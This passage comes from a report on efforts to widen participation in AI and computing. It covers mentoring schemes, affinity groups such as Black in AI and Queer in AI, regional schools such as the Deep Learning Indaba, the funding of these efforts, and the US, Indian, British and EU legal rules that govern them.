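Even a successful Ignite would have a small effect on the whole workforce. If it raised participants' chance of a technology job by 15 percentage points, as mentoring did in Poland, its 1,504 places would put about 230 more people in such jobs. At the rate the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects, about 35,000 data scientist jobs become available in the United States over the same 18 months.

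Break Through Tech, which began at Cornell Tech in New York in 2016, runs a similar but longer programme. Students start with a summer course in machine learning, then work in teams on real projects and receive career advice and mentoring. According to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Break Through Tech AI*, the programme at MIT is free and lasts 18 months, and students receive a stipend so that those who need paid work can take part. The organisation was set up with women in mind, but its recent participants include at least one man.

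The organisation also arranges short internships. More than 580 students took part in 2024, and over 77% later found a longer internship or a full-time job, according to Break Through Tech's *2024 Year in Review*. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the internships and how much to the students' own ability and effort. Break Through Tech now runs its programmes nationally rather than locally. Its AI programme is still running, and Colorado College's *Computer Science Student Accepted Into Break Through Tech's AI Program* describes a student in the 2026–27 cohort.

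The competition site Kaggle created a mentoring scheme, later renamed KaggleX, for Black, Indigenous and other people of colour. It matched participants with experienced data scientists for several months while they completed a project. In 2024 applicants had to enter a prediction contest. This requirement helps mentors find people who can finish the work, but makes participants' later success harder to attribute to the mentoring.

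In 2020 the British government and the Office for Students, England's university regulator, began funding master's courses in AI and data science for graduates of other subjects. The first phase aimed to provide 2,500 places, with £10,000 scholarships for up to 1,000 students from underrepresented groups, including women, Black people and disabled people. In 2022 the government announced up to 2,000 more scholarships.

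These conversion courses give people a second chance after they have chosen a first degree, which Ignite cannot do. A fair evaluation would need to compare scholarship holders with similar applicants who did not get a scholarship, because some holders would have paid for the course themselves or found data work without it.

### Changing individuals or changing workplaces

Some critics object that mentoring and training leave it to people to adapt while universities and employers stay as they are. Wu and colleagues argued that exercises teaching students to think differently about stress or ability make students responsible for fitting in, when universities should improve the conditions in which they learn. *Lifting as we climb*, an article based on interviews with women in neural engineering, also recommends changes in university policy, although many of the women had found mentors and peer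 networks valuable.

AI4ALL's own survey gives the criticism some support. After the same programme, 49% of respondents who were Black, Latino or Indigenous women or non-binary people had found internships, compared with 81% of those who belonged to none of these groups. Employers' choices may explain part of the gap, as may differences in experience or contacts, but the training did not remove it. Preparing people for a first job also can't correct unequal pay and promotion later, which Hunt found to be a major reason women leave engineering.

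But mentoring can also change the circumstances of the person who receives it. An introduction to a hiring manager gives a woman access that well-connected applicants already have. The trial of all-women groups changed the setting and required nothing extra of the women. Organisations can also help individuals while reforming hiring or promotion. A student who needs a job this year may benefit from mentoring even if her future employer takes ten years to change.

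### Who does the mentoring

Mentoring can also load unpaid work onto the few senior members of an underrepresented group. Dare IT's 151 mentors each gave about 17 weekly sessions, or roughly 2,570 in total. At an effect of 15.3 points, their work led to about 23 additional women in technology jobs:

2,570 sessions / 23 additional jobs ≈ 110 sessions per job

That is about 110 hours of volunteers' time if a session lasts an hour. The programme may be worth that time, but the women who volunteer could have spent it on their own careers. The shortage of volunteers also limits the programme's size. In spring 2021, Dare IT received more than 1,000 applications for 150 places.

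The burden is heavier for smaller groups. In computing departments, Black, Hispanic and Indigenous people are about 3% of full professors but 12.9% of new computer science doctoral students, counting only US residents whose race is known. If every student had a mentor who was a full professor from the same broad group, each Black, Hispanic or Indigenous professor would mentor roughly five times as many students as each of the other professors.

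Organisers could recruit more men as mentors, since men hold many of the senior posts from which a mentor can introduce someone to an employer. The Massachusetts trial, often cited against this, was too small to settle the question. Women with male mentors did about as well as women with none, but even the gap in internships between women with male and female mentors was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Dare IT used only female mentors, so its trial can't show whether men would have done as well.

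Another option is to use less of mentors' time. The economists' workshop took two days, with one or two senior women for every four or five participants. The portfolio course needed even less of mentors' time. It cost $15 a place and raised the share of participants in technology jobs by 11.3 percentage points, which works out at about $130 for each additional woman in such a job. Employers could also pay mentors or count mentoring towards promotion, which would reduce the unfairness but not the number of hours needed.

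## Affinity groups, workshops and regional schools

Machine learning researchers publish their main results more often at conferences than in journals. A paper at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the three leading general meetings, counts towards a doctorate, a job or a promotion. Companies send recruiters to these meetings, and students meet future supervisors and co-authors there, contacts they would not make by reading the papers at home.

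Attending a conference takes money and often a visa. An accepted paper helps, because many universities pay for travel only if the traveller is presenting. Knowing somebody there also helps. Affinity groups try to provide whichever of these a person lacks. Regional schools offer teaching and contacts closer to home.

### How the groups began

Women in Machine Learning (WiML) is the oldest of the four best-known groups. According to WiML, its founders tried to list every woman they knew of in the field and came up with ten names. Hanna Wallach, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Lisa Wainer then proposed a session of talks and posters at the 2006 Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing. WiML has held a workshop alongside NeurIPS every year since 2008.

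Black in AI also grew out of a count, after Timnit Gebru found only six Black people at the 2016 NeurIPS meeting in Barcelona. Black in AI puts attendance at 5,500, while the MacArthur Foundation's *Strengthening AI Diversity* gives 8,500, the number West and colleagues quoted. The lower figure is more likely, because the meeting did not reach about 8,000 people until the following year. By either figure, about one attendee in a thousand was Black.

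Gebru and Rediet Abebe, then a doctoral student at Cornell, founded the group in 2017 and held its first workshop at NeurIPS that December. The number of Black attendees rose to 500 that year, according to The Gradient's *The Far-Reaching Impact of Dr. Timnit Gebru*. Gebru may have undercounted in 2016, so the real increase was probably smaller. But a doctorate takes about five years, so many of the newcomers must already have been working or studying in or near the field without attending the conference. The conference's move from Barcelona to California probably also made it easier for Black Americans to attend.

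Queer in AI started with an informal meetup at the same 2017 conference. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Queer In AI*, counted 13 workshops and 35 social events by the end of 2022. The group had a president and officers for two years, then dropped those roles because no small group could speak for such a varied community. Volunteers now organise most events in open online channels that any member can join. LatinX in AI has run a one-day workshop at NeurIPS since 2018, according to NeurIPS (2025).

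The table gives each group's size and recent activity. The size figures come from the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), the MacArthur Foundation's *Black in AI*, and Ovalle and colleagues.

| Group | First event | Size | Recent activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in Machine Learning | 2006 | 1,157 people at its 2022 NeurIPS workshop | Symposium at ICML 2026 |
| Black in AI | 2017 | More than 6,000 members in over 100 countries | Paused its NeurIPS workshop in 2025; appointed a board member in May 2026 |
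| Queer in AI | 2017 | About 870 members in more than 47 countries by early 2023 | Workshops at two conferences in 2025 |
| LatinX in AI | 2018 | – | NeurIPS workshop in 2025 |

Attendance at WiML's workshop grew 13-fold between 2010 and 2022. NeurIPS grew roughly tenfold over the same period, so most of the increase reflects the growth of the field.

The affinity groups at NeurIPS change from year to year. Seven held workshops in 2022, according to AIhub's *Affinity group round-up from NeurIPS 2022* (2022). Only four of them were on the conference's 2025 list: WiML, LatinX in AI, Queer in AI and Indigenous in AI. Muslims in ML and a group for newcomers to the field had joined them, while Black in AI, Global South in AI and North Africans in ML were not on it.

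### Paying for the journey

Black in AI ran the largest travel scheme of the four groups. Applicants had to show financial need and have a paper accepted for the group's workshop, according to Black in AI's *Research Travel Grant Program*. By June 2025 the group had helped more than 600 people from over 40 countries attend NeurIPS and distributed more than $2 million, or about $3,300 a person if all of it went on travel. The programme's page lists 519 grantees and more than $1 million, or about $1,900 each. The two sets of figures may cover different periods or kinds of spending.

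The scheme then stopped for at least a year. In *BAI’s NeurIPS Workshop and Travel Grant Program* (2025), Black in AI announced that it would pause both the grants and the workshop to assess their long-term effects and look for forms of support it could sustain. It mentioned its supporters' changing priorities but did not say that money had run out.

Sending money abroad can be difficult even when a group has the funds. Ovalle and colleagues reported that PayPal works badly in China, India and many African countries, so Queer in AI had to use slower bank transfers, which only the chief executive of its parent organisation could approve. Payments also set off false fraud alerts, which took up volunteers' time.

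### Presenting work and meeting people

Affinity groups run their own calls for papers, so people can present work before they have a paper at the main conference. WiML's workshop does not formally publish the work, so authors can submit the same research elsewhere, but a presentation there carries less weight on a CV than a published paper.

The workshops also set aside time for participants to meet each other. LatinX in AI's programme includes talks, posters, a panel and a mentoring session, and WiML organises mentoring on subjects such as publishing and choosing between university and company jobs. About half the respondents to WiML's 2022 survey were doctoral students and another fifth were research or data scientists, so a student could meet people a few years ahead of her.

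Attending a workshop can still require registration for the main conference, as WiML's 2025 workshop did with NeurIPS. According to NeurIPS, four groups held a joint poster session in 2019 that anyone could enter without a conference registration.

Queer in AI has also tried to change conferences. During the pandemic, its members found that some registration platforms required attendees to give their legal names and that chat filters blocked words such as "lesbian". They wrote a guide for organisers, though Ovalle and colleagues acknowledged that few had adopted it. Queer in AI's campaign to let transgender authors correct their names on old papers was more successful, and most AI conferences and publishers now have a procedure for this.

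### Applying for a doctorate

Applying to American doctoral programmes can cost more than $1,000 in fees, tests and transcripts. Queer in AI began paying these costs in 2020, and by early 2023 it had given 160 people a total of about $128,000, or roughly $800 each. Among the 46 who returned a feedback form, the aid let the typical applicant apply to about six more programmes, and 40% said the money had kept them from skipping groceries or bills. The feedback shows that the aid relieved hardship, but not how many more people won places.

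Ovalle and colleagues were uneasy about the scheme because its money ends up with wealthy universities and testing companies. Black in AI has tried to reduce the costs themselves. It reports securing more than 700 fee waivers and persuading over 20 leading institutions to drop the GRE, a standardised test for graduate admission, from their computer science requirements. Dropping the test helps every applicant, even those who don't know of the group. But many American departments stopped requiring the GRE when test centres closed in 2020, so it's hard to say how many would have kept it without the campaign.

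Black in AI also gives applicants mentors, information sessions and shared documents that explain the process, according to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Black in AI*. The group has supported more than 900 students this way since 2018. Black US residents earned only 14 of the computer science doctorates in the 2025 Taulbee Survey, so even a modest effect should eventually be visible there. If a tenth of the 900 were US residents who finished a computer science doctorate because of the help, there would be about 90 more graduates over several years. Many of the 900 probably come from other countries, though, and would not be included in the survey's count of Black US residents.

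### Visas and the choice of city

Travel grants don't help people who can't get visas. When NeurIPS met in Montreal in 2018, more than half of the Black in AI speakers could not get Canadian visas, according to The Gradient. In a 2024 discussion described in *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025), participants said that people in some countries wait more than two years for a US visa interview. NeurIPS usually announces paper decisions only about ten weeks before the meeting.

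Affinity groups can't overturn visa decisions, so Gebru pressed organisers to move a conference instead. ICLR chose Addis Ababa for 2020, but the pandemic forced it online. In 2023 it met in Kigali, Rwanda, and became the first major AI conference held in Africa. Rwanda issued visas on arrival to people of every nationality, free for African Union citizens, according to the Society for Conservation Biology's *Travel Tips* for another congress in Kigali that year. The organisers of AfricaNLP, an ICLR workshop on African languages, called the meeting a rare chance to bring many African researchers together.

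Registrations from Africa rose from 16 at the previous in-person ICLR, in New Orleans, to 261 in Kigali. *ICLR 2023*, an attendee's blog post, reports these figures, which were shown at the conference. The increase is too large to be chance, but some of the 261 came for only part of the week. The blogger skipped the first three days because of the price and work, and got in for the last two through a local event.

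ICLR warned that the relocated meeting was "drastically" more expensive to run, citing higher prices, fewer places at the venue and a large fall in sponsorship. Technology companies were cutting budgets in early 2023, so the location may not explain the lost sponsorship.

A host city that one group can enter may be unsafe for another. ICLR had planned to meet in Ethiopia, which criminalises same-sex relations. When EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, was held in Abu Dhabi in 2022, its organisers asked Queer in AI to approve their safety measures. The group refused, partly because it did not think it could speak for all queer people.

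Some conferences now meet in several cities at once. NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, for about 500 people. NeurIPS (2025) cited visa difficulties and rising attendance, and promised priority to authors who could not travel to San Diego. The second site had room for about 240 posters, while the conference accepted more than 5,000 papers. Mexico requires visas from citizens of most African countries, so the site was more useful to Latin Americans than to Africans.

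NeurIPS chose Sydney for its December 2026 conference, with smaller meetings in Paris and Atlanta. All three cities are in rich countries, and NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* makes attendees responsible for their own visa applications. ICLR met in Rio de Janeiro in 2026.

Moving a conference may change who attends long before it changes who publishes. *Behind Recommender Systems* (2023) examined RecSys, a conference on software that recommends things such as films and products, and found that more than two-thirds of authors at the conference came from fewer than ten countries. Participation from poorer countries had risen slightly, but the study judged it too early to credit the conference's efforts, because AI research was growing worldwide and people could now attend more cheaply online.

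### Women in Data Science and R-Ladies

In data science, the best-known groups for women rely less on research conferences. Women in Data Science began in 2015 as a one-day conference at Stanford University, where the speakers were women and people of any gender could attend. Volunteers then started holding events under the same name in other countries. The organisation also runs a yearly "datathon", in which teams, many of them beginners, compete to make predictions from a real dataset.

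R-Ladies is a network of local clubs for women and people of other underrepresented genders who use R, a programming language for statistics. Gabriela de Queiroz, a data scientist, started it in San Francisco in 2012, and it now has chapters in dozens of countries. Members teach one another at free evening meetings. Participants don't need an accepted paper, a flight or a visa, so analysts can attend even if their employers wouldn't send them to NeurIPS. However, they are less likely to meet someone who can offer them a research job than they would be at NeurIPS.

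### Schools in Africa and Latin America

The Deep Learning Indaba is the largest of the regional schools. "Indaba" is a Zulu word for a gathering to discuss important matters. African researchers held the first in Johannesburg in 2017, and about 700 people came to the third, in Nairobi (Lisaius, *AI Solutions Sourced Locally*, written for the Rockefeller Foundation). The 2025 meeting in Kigali had 988 people in person and more than 200 online.

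The week-long Deep Learning Indaba combines a school with a research conference. In 2025 participants took tutorials on the foundations of machine learning, language models and other subjects, could choose from 12 workshops, and presented 277 posters. The Indaba's *Urunana Impact Report 2025* (2026) also describes its first full set of published proceedings, for which reviewers accepted 19 of about 95 papers. New reviewers received training. A separate mentoring scheme matched 135 pairs during the year.

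Volunteers do most of the work, and some of them live abroad. One of the three general chairs in 2025 was Afonja, a doctoral researcher in Germany who also co-founded a teaching group in Lagos (Afonja 2025, *Building Africa's AI Future Together*). Staff from companies such as Google teach some of the sessions.

The Indaba received 2,974 applications for 2025, about three for every person who attended. It awarded 390 travel grants, enough for roughly two in five attendees. Its 38 funders and partners included companies, charities and government bodies. Women's share of attendees fell from 50% in 2024 to between 40% and 44%, depending on which of the organisation's figures is right. The number of women still rose, from about 300 to about 400, because the meeting grew.

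The Indaba also supports smaller national events called IndabaX. In 2025, local teams held 44 of them, with an average grant of about $2,000 and about 6,000 participants in total. The grants came to about $15 per person, and local sponsors and free venues covered other costs. Some of these events have become research conferences. IndabaX Nigeria received 176 papers in 2026 and accepted 32 (Folorunso, Ogundokun and Oladipo, 2026, *Preface*).

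Data Science Africa started in 2015 with a summer school in Nyeri, Kenya, and has since held events in other African cities. It emphasises practical work. Lecturers from African and foreign universities spend several days teaching participants to handle data, and a workshop follows in which people present projects on subjects such as crop disease and public health. Universities host the events, and grants and sponsors help keep them cheap for students.

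Latin America's counterpart is Khipu, which its founders modelled partly on the Indaba. Its first three meetings were in Montevideo in 2019 and 2023 and in Santiago in 2025. Students apply for places, and sponsors pay for some of them to travel. The teachers include researchers from the region, Latin Americans working abroad and foreign visitors.

The African Masters of Machine Intelligence offers much more training to far fewer people. Moustapha Cissé, a Senegalese researcher, founded the one-year degree in Kigali in 2018 within the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, a network of graduate schools. Facebook and Google paid for it, and its first class had about 30 students on full scholarships. Researchers from universities and companies around the world flew in to teach short, intensive courses. Some graduates went on to doctorates in Europe or North America, while others took jobs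 in Africa, including at the laboratory Cissé set up for Google in Accra, Ghana.

### What head counts leave out

Most of the evidence for these programmes is attendance figures and participants' feedback. Attendees of the 2025 Indaba gave it an average of 4.5 out of 5 for helping to shape their ideas about future study or careers. Members of Queer in AI gave the group's own workshops 4.2 out of 5 for how welcome they felt, and gave AI conferences in general 3.4. Such ratings can help organisers improve an event, but respondents have usually chosen to attend and may be the ones who liked it most.

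The Indaba's leaders wrote that the long-term effects on careers and institutions "have not, until now, been systematically evidenced". They now plan to survey former participants immediately after the event, then six and twelve months later. The surveys will show where participants go, but not whether they would have gone there without the Indaba.

The Indaba has three applicants for each place, so it could measure what attending the week adds. If its selectors score applications, it could compare the people just above the cut-off with those just below. The two groups should be very similar, so comparing their later papers, degrees and jobs would be a fair test. Black in AI could have done the same with its travel grants, and may still be able to if it kept the scores.

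Paper counts so far show no large change at the top of the field. Only two lead authors of NeurIPS papers in 2025 worked in Africa. These counts capture only part of the schools' effect, because most participants are students or work on applied problems, and those who publish from Toronto, for example, count as Canadian. The Indaba has also helped start lasting research networks, including Masakhane, which grew out of one of its workshops.

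### Whether training leads to emigration

A school that introduces talented students to foreign professors may help them emigrate. Much of the top-level research by Africans already happens abroad. *Towards a Better Understanding of the Computer Vision Research Community in Africa* (2023) looked at ten years of papers at CVPR, the leading conference on computer vision. It identified 49 authors who worked outside Africa but had earlier belonged to an African institution. Even with such emigrants included, African authors accounted for only about 0.2% of the papers.

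The study suggested that foreign universities had taken in African graduate students and encouraged their research, and raised the question of why these students had not published at CVPR from their African institutions. Limited access to chips, supervisors and travel money is probably part of the answer. A student who lacks all three at home has a strong reason to leave, even if she has attended a summer school.

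Emigrants can also strengthen research at home. Afonja helped organise the Indaba from Germany, and the African master's degree depended on a founder who had worked at Facebook and Google. Former participants who live abroad can supervise students remotely or invite them onto a project. But a university in Kampala or Accra also needs staff who are there all year to teach its courses and run its laboratories.

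A school's location probably matters less than the opportunities available afterwards. A week-long school can inspire someone to seek a doctorate, but if the only funded places are overseas, they will have to leave the region to take one. The best safeguard is to fund doctoral places and research jobs in the region. To measure the problem, a school would have to record where its participants and similar applicants it turned away live five or ten years later.

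### Whether separate workshops integrate or isolate

Separate events could isolate participants from the rest of a conference. A student presenting at an affinity workshop may miss a tutorial or the chance to meet people outside the group. Workshops for different groups can also overlap. In 2025, WiML and LatinX in AI both held their NeurIPS workshops on Tuesday 2 December, so a Latina researcher could not attend both in full.

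Affinity groups' workshops are often open to people outside the group. WiML requires its presenters to be women or non-binary but invites everyone to attend. LatinX in AI has a similar rule, and the first Black in AI workshop welcomed people of all races. In WiML's 2022 survey, 37% of respondents were women, 26% were men and 36% preferred not to give their gender. The AI Index called women the majority, but this was true only among respondents who gave their gender, 58% of whom were women.

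WiML also doesn't seem to confine women to research about women or fairness. At most 15% of submissions to its 2022 workshop were mainly about the social aspects of machine learning, and the most common subjects were applications and algorithms. Queer in AI's 2025 workshop at EurIPS, a European conference, was about identity. *Queering the Audits* (2026) describes how the 16 participants spent 90 minutes looking for ways AI systems, such as chatbots and content filters, might harm queer people. Both kinds of event can be useful, but they prepare people for different work.

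The trial of all-women training groups gives some reason to think a separate setting helps, though its participants were unemployed women taking online courses, not researchers at a conference. A direct test would check whether affinity workshop presenters later publish in the main conference more often than similar people whose abstracts narrowly missed selection.

### The dispute over company sponsorship

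Companies have paid for much of this work from the start. Facebook, Microsoft and Google were the leading sponsors of the first Black in AI workshop, which was free to attend. In return, sponsors often get access to potential recruits. Queer in AI, for example, offers sponsors short speaking slots, recruiting booths and the CVs of members who agree to share them. This can also help students who are looking for jobs.

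Critics within the groups worry about dependence on corporate funding. In 2022 companies provided $78,000 of Queer in AI's income of about $97,000, or 81%. Ovalle and colleagues argued that some of these companies contribute to oppression, for example through technology used to police Palestinians, and that relying on their money calls the group's independence into question. A group that campaigns against harmful AI may also hesitate to criticise companies that fund its members' travel.

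In 2021 Black in AI and Queer in AI jointly dropped Google as a sponsor after its conflict with Gebru over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru's employment there ended in December 2020. She said Google had fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. Dropping Google cost Queer in AI $20,000 a year, enough to cover application costs for about 25 prospective doctoral students at its average grant. A group can turn down a large sponsor, but its poorest members may bear much of the financial loss.

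The Indaba limits the risk by having many funders. Its largest donor provides less than 15% of the annual budget, so losing any one donor would hurt the Indaba but not close it. According to Google Research's *Google at Deep Learning Indaba 2026*, Google remains a sponsor and its researchers teach there. InstaDeep, an AI company founded in Tunisia, has paid for students' travel.

The Indaba has many sponsors, but who should shape African AI is still unsettled. The theme of the 2026 Indaba, in Lagos, was "Sovereign Intelligence", the idea that Africans should build and control their own systems and data. Nigatu (2026), in *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape*, reported that participants in her workshop there disagreed about whether to seek private investment for fast growth or grow more slowly under community control. She also argued that control over data means little without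 control over computing power and funding, which the Indaba's travel grants and tutorials can't provide.

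## Who pays for participation programmes and what the law allows

Technology companies, foundations and governments provide most of the money for participation programmes. Universities lend rooms and staff, and volunteers give their time. *Architecting an Adaptive Workforce* (2025), a report from the US National Center for Women & Information Technology (NCWIT), lists 23 sponsors. About half are technology or telecommunications companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Google, and most of the rest are financial firms, drug companies and foundations.

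Foundation grants can be small. Craig Newmark Philanthropies gave $10,000 in 2024 to Girls Garage, which runs free building classes for teenagers, according to Girls Garage's *Craig Newmark Philanthropies renews support*. Government grants are often much larger. In 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, awarded $48 million to nine alliances for broadening participation in computing, an average of about $5.3 million each. According to NSF, one alliance mentors Black doctoral students, one links more than 70 colleges that enroll many Hispanic students, and one serves people with disabilities. The National Center for Women & Information Technology (NCWIT) led another of the nine.

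### Two closures in 2024

Women Who Code began in San Francisco in 2011 and grew to 360,000 members. Volunteers led its local groups, and a small staff ran daily operations. By the organization's own count, volunteers gave more than a million hours. Even at $10 an hour, that time would be worth more than the roughly $6 million the organization gave out in scholarships and conference tickets.

The organisation still needed cash. On 18 April 2024, it announced that its board had voted to dissolve the organisation because of "factors that have materially impacted our funding sources". Women Who Code's *The End of an Era* (2024) doesn't specify those factors. The BBC's *Influential women's tech network shuts down unexpectedly* noted that technology companies had recently laid off staff.

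Girls in Tech closed in July 2024 for lack of money. It had 130,000 members and had moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Nashville in 2022 to cut costs, according to People of Color in Tech's *Girls In Tech Closes Its Doors After 17 Years* (2024). Its founder, Adriana Gascoigne, told GamesBeat that the trouble had begun with the pandemic and that corporate sponsors and major donors had become scarcer since 2023. A single sponsor could support several activities. Amazon, for example, promised in *A vision for empowering women to lead the tech industry* to support the group's annual conference, careers fair, hackathon and mentoring scheme.

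Having many sponsors does little to protect a programme if they all cut spending together. Suppose that ten companies each pay a tenth of a programme's budget, and that each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. If their decisions are unrelated, the chance that at least five leave in the same year is about 1 in 600. If they only ever leave together, because of an industry downturn, the chance is 1 in 10.

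Both closures came before the federal government turned against diversity programmes in 2025, so that change can't have caused them. A federal award did not guarantee survival either. CSforALL, which promoted computing in schools and led one of NSF's nine alliances, stopped operating on 31 December 2024 so that its board could reconsider its mission, according to Tanimoto, an officer of a computing teachers' association.

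### The 2023 ruling and the 2025 orders

In June 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had acted unlawfully by considering race in admissions. Universities may still consider an essay or other account of how race has affected the applicant's life, if they tie it to that person's character or abilities.

The case was about race in admissions, not sex, and it did not involve mentoring or conference grants. Courts judge unequal treatment by race more strictly than unequal treatment by sex. A government that treats people differently by race must show that doing so is necessary for a "compelling" purpose, such as remedying specific, proven discrimination. If it treats them differently by sex, it must show that doing so is substantially related to an important purpose.

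Private programmes also face legal risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the Fearless Fund, an investment firm, from running a contest that gave $20,000 grants only to businesses owned by Black women. The court relied on an 1866 law against racial discrimination in contracts, which applies even to organisations that take no public money. The fund later ended the contest.

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end their diversity programmes and "equity-related" grants (Executive Order 14151). The next day, Order 14173 required federal contractors and grant recipients to certify that they ran no diversity programmes that broke anti-discrimination law. An executive order can't change that law, but a false certificate can lead to triple damages, so a university unsure whether a scholarship is legal has a strong reason to drop it. Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze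 Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule* reported that a Maryland judge had refused to block an order requiring contractors to disavow "racially discriminatory DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] activities".

### The National Science Foundation's ended grants

On 18 April 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced new priorities that required projects to broaden participation to create opportunities for all Americans and barred them from favouring some groups over others. The NSF began ending existing grants the same day. The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research* (2025) gave an early count of 402 terminated grants worth $233 million, based on figures from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office.

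AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) counted more than 1,700 terminated grants by May, including nearly 200 that NSF ended as part of a wider cut to Harvard's funding. About 800 of the grants were for science and technology education. Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026) reported about 1,600 terminated grants worth more than $1 billion, an average of at least $600,000 each. More than half of the first 1,500 were meant to bring in underrepresented groups, according to Chicago State University's *NSF’s grant cuts fall heaviest on scientists from underrepresented groups*. These totals cover all sciences and don't show how much computing programmes lost.

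Individual cases give some idea of the effect on computing. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) describes how NSF withdrew two grants from GenderMag, a method for finding software features that work less well for women. NSF also ended TAPDINTO-STEM (2025), an alliance for students with disabilities. Portland State University lost a grant of almost $1 million one year into a three-year programme of semiconductor internships. Andrea Goforth, one of the professors in charge, told the American Institute of Physics (AIP) that the likely reason was the word "Diverse" in the programme's name. In a notice that LSMCE (2025) published, NSF told another project that staff had "carefully and individually reviewed" each award and that the project could not appeal.

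### Where the court cases stand

Six education and labour organisations sued NSF in June 2025. Their complaint, Democracy Forward's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), cites laws in which Congress said that NSF's director "shall" fund work to increase the participation of underrepresented groups. On this view, NSF can't drop that goal merely because a president dislikes it. In its statement of priorities, however, NSF promised to keep supporting research on participation in line with the law.

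Judge Jia Cobb refused that September to restore the grants while the case went on. She concluded that claims over past terminations probably belonged in a different court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*. In March 2026 she let the challenge to the change in priorities proceed, but she has not yet decided whether the change was lawful.

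University of California researchers have had more success. Judge Rita Lin ordered agencies to restore the researchers' grants, and an appeals court partly upheld her order in May 2026. It found that the researchers would probably succeed in arguing that the government had violated free speech by ending grants because of the views they seemed to express. The Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal on 16 November 2026. Lotz (2026) reported in *SCOTUS gives DEI a boost after national assault* that the Justice Department would keep fighting the order.

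The amount at stake is unclear. Daily Bruin's *Supreme Court will not hear Trump administration’s appeal regarding UC grant suspension* (2026) gives $150 million, while LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) gives roughly $1 billion, possibly because they count different sets of grants. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the appeal sets no national precedent.

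The California case limits the government's power to end a grant because of its viewpoint, but it doesn't settle whether a public programme may admit only women or only Black students. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, addressed that question in August 2026. Its *Constitutionality of the National Science Foundation's STEM Programs* (2026) examined nine of the foundation's programmes. It found three unconstitutional as a whole, because they existed to support racial or ethnic minorities or colleges with many Hispanic students. It said two others could continue without their preferences for women, and four if the foundation ran them without regard to race or sex.

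| Who the programme is for | The opinion's view of NSF funding |
|---|---|
| A racial or ethnic group | Not allowed without proof of specific, unlawful past discrimination |
| Women only | Not allowed on the evidence Congress had gathered |
| Tribal colleges | Allowed, because tribes are political bodies |
| People who are poor, disabled or from rural areas | Allowed, if race plays no part in the choice |
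| Everyone, on a subject that mainly helps women | Allowed, for example training to prevent harassment |

Under this reading, NSF could pay for a museum exhibition about women scientists that anyone can visit, but not a girls-only coding event. A group's low share of the field alone would never justify a preference. The three rejected programmes account for about $104 million of NSF's $938 million for science and technology education, according to FedScoop's *DOJ finds three federal STEM education programs unconstitutional*.

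The opinion binds agencies in practice, but it is not a court ruling, and a judge could disagree. Congress had also told NSF to spend set amounts on these programmes in 2026. George Whitesides, a Democratic congressman, told FedScoop that courts had for decades accepted efforts to encourage minority students into technical careers.

### How programmes changed

Some organisers keep their activities but open them to everyone. MIT did this with a summer course for minority high-school students in 2003, long before the Supreme Court's ruling. Others change how they describe themselves. NCWIT's Aspirations in Computing awards began as a scheme for girls, but its 2025 report calls participants "technologists" and doesn't mention sex. The new wording doesn't prove that the entry rules changed.

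NCWIT also noticed that employers were backing fewer efforts to change workplace culture in 2025, and responded by offering more courses for individuals. Critics of mentoring want programmes to move the other way, from helping individuals to changing workplace culture.

A third option is to choose people by family income or by whether their parents went to university. How well this works depends on the group. Suppose that 10% of applicants are Black, and that half of the Black applicants and a quarter of the others come from poor families. If a programme accepted only poor applicants, its pool would be 18% Black. But girls are as likely as boys to grow up poor. If women are 25% of applicants at every income level, they will also be 25% of the poor applicants.

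Few organisers have published figures on who took part before and after a redesign, so the clearest evidence comes from university admissions. At MIT, a major source of computer scientists, the share of Black students fell from 15% of the class that entered in 2023 to 5% of the class that entered in 2024, the first admitted after the ruling. The Hispanic share fell from 16% to 11%, while the Asian American share rose from 40% to 47%. But at Yale and Princeton, the Black share barely changed that year.

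A programme open to everyone can still attract mostly underrepresented people, as AI4ALL's machine learning course does. Where a programme advertises and what it teaches may affect who joins as much as its eligibility rules do.

### India, Britain and the European Union

India's national universities must by law reserve 15% of places for Scheduled Castes (formerly "untouchable" groups), 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes, 27% for other disadvantaged castes and 10% for poor applicants outside those groups. Better-off families among the other disadvantaged castes don't qualify.

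The Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's leading engineering colleges, added extra places for women in 2018. Women's share of new undergraduates rose from about 8% in 2016 to about 20% in 2020. The colleges did not have to take places from men, but teaching more students costs more. This rise is much larger than any of the mentoring schemes could produce, but it covers all of engineering, and some of the women would otherwise have studied engineering elsewhere.

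Britain allows targeted help but generally forbids quotas. Under the Equality Act 2010, an organisation can run training or mentoring for a group that is disadvantaged or has unusually low participation, if the measure is proportionate. An employer can also prefer a candidate from such a group when two candidates are equally qualified. The government's scholarships for AI conversion courses fit within these rules.

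European Union law lets member states give specific advantages to the underrepresented sex at work, but its courts have rejected giving that sex automatic preference. In 2019 Eindhoven University of Technology, in the Netherlands, reserved all its permanent academic jobs for women for the first six months of recruitment. The country's human rights institute found this too broad in 2020, and the university brought back a narrower version the next year. Since 2022, universities and public bodies have also needed a gender equality plan to receive money from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund.

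UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, has less power. In 2021 its 193 member states adopted the non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which urges governments to set aside public money for gender-related schemes and to encourage women to study, research and found companies in AI. UNESCO also runs Women4Ethical AI, a network of experts who advise governments and companies. Neither the recommendation nor the network creates places on courses.

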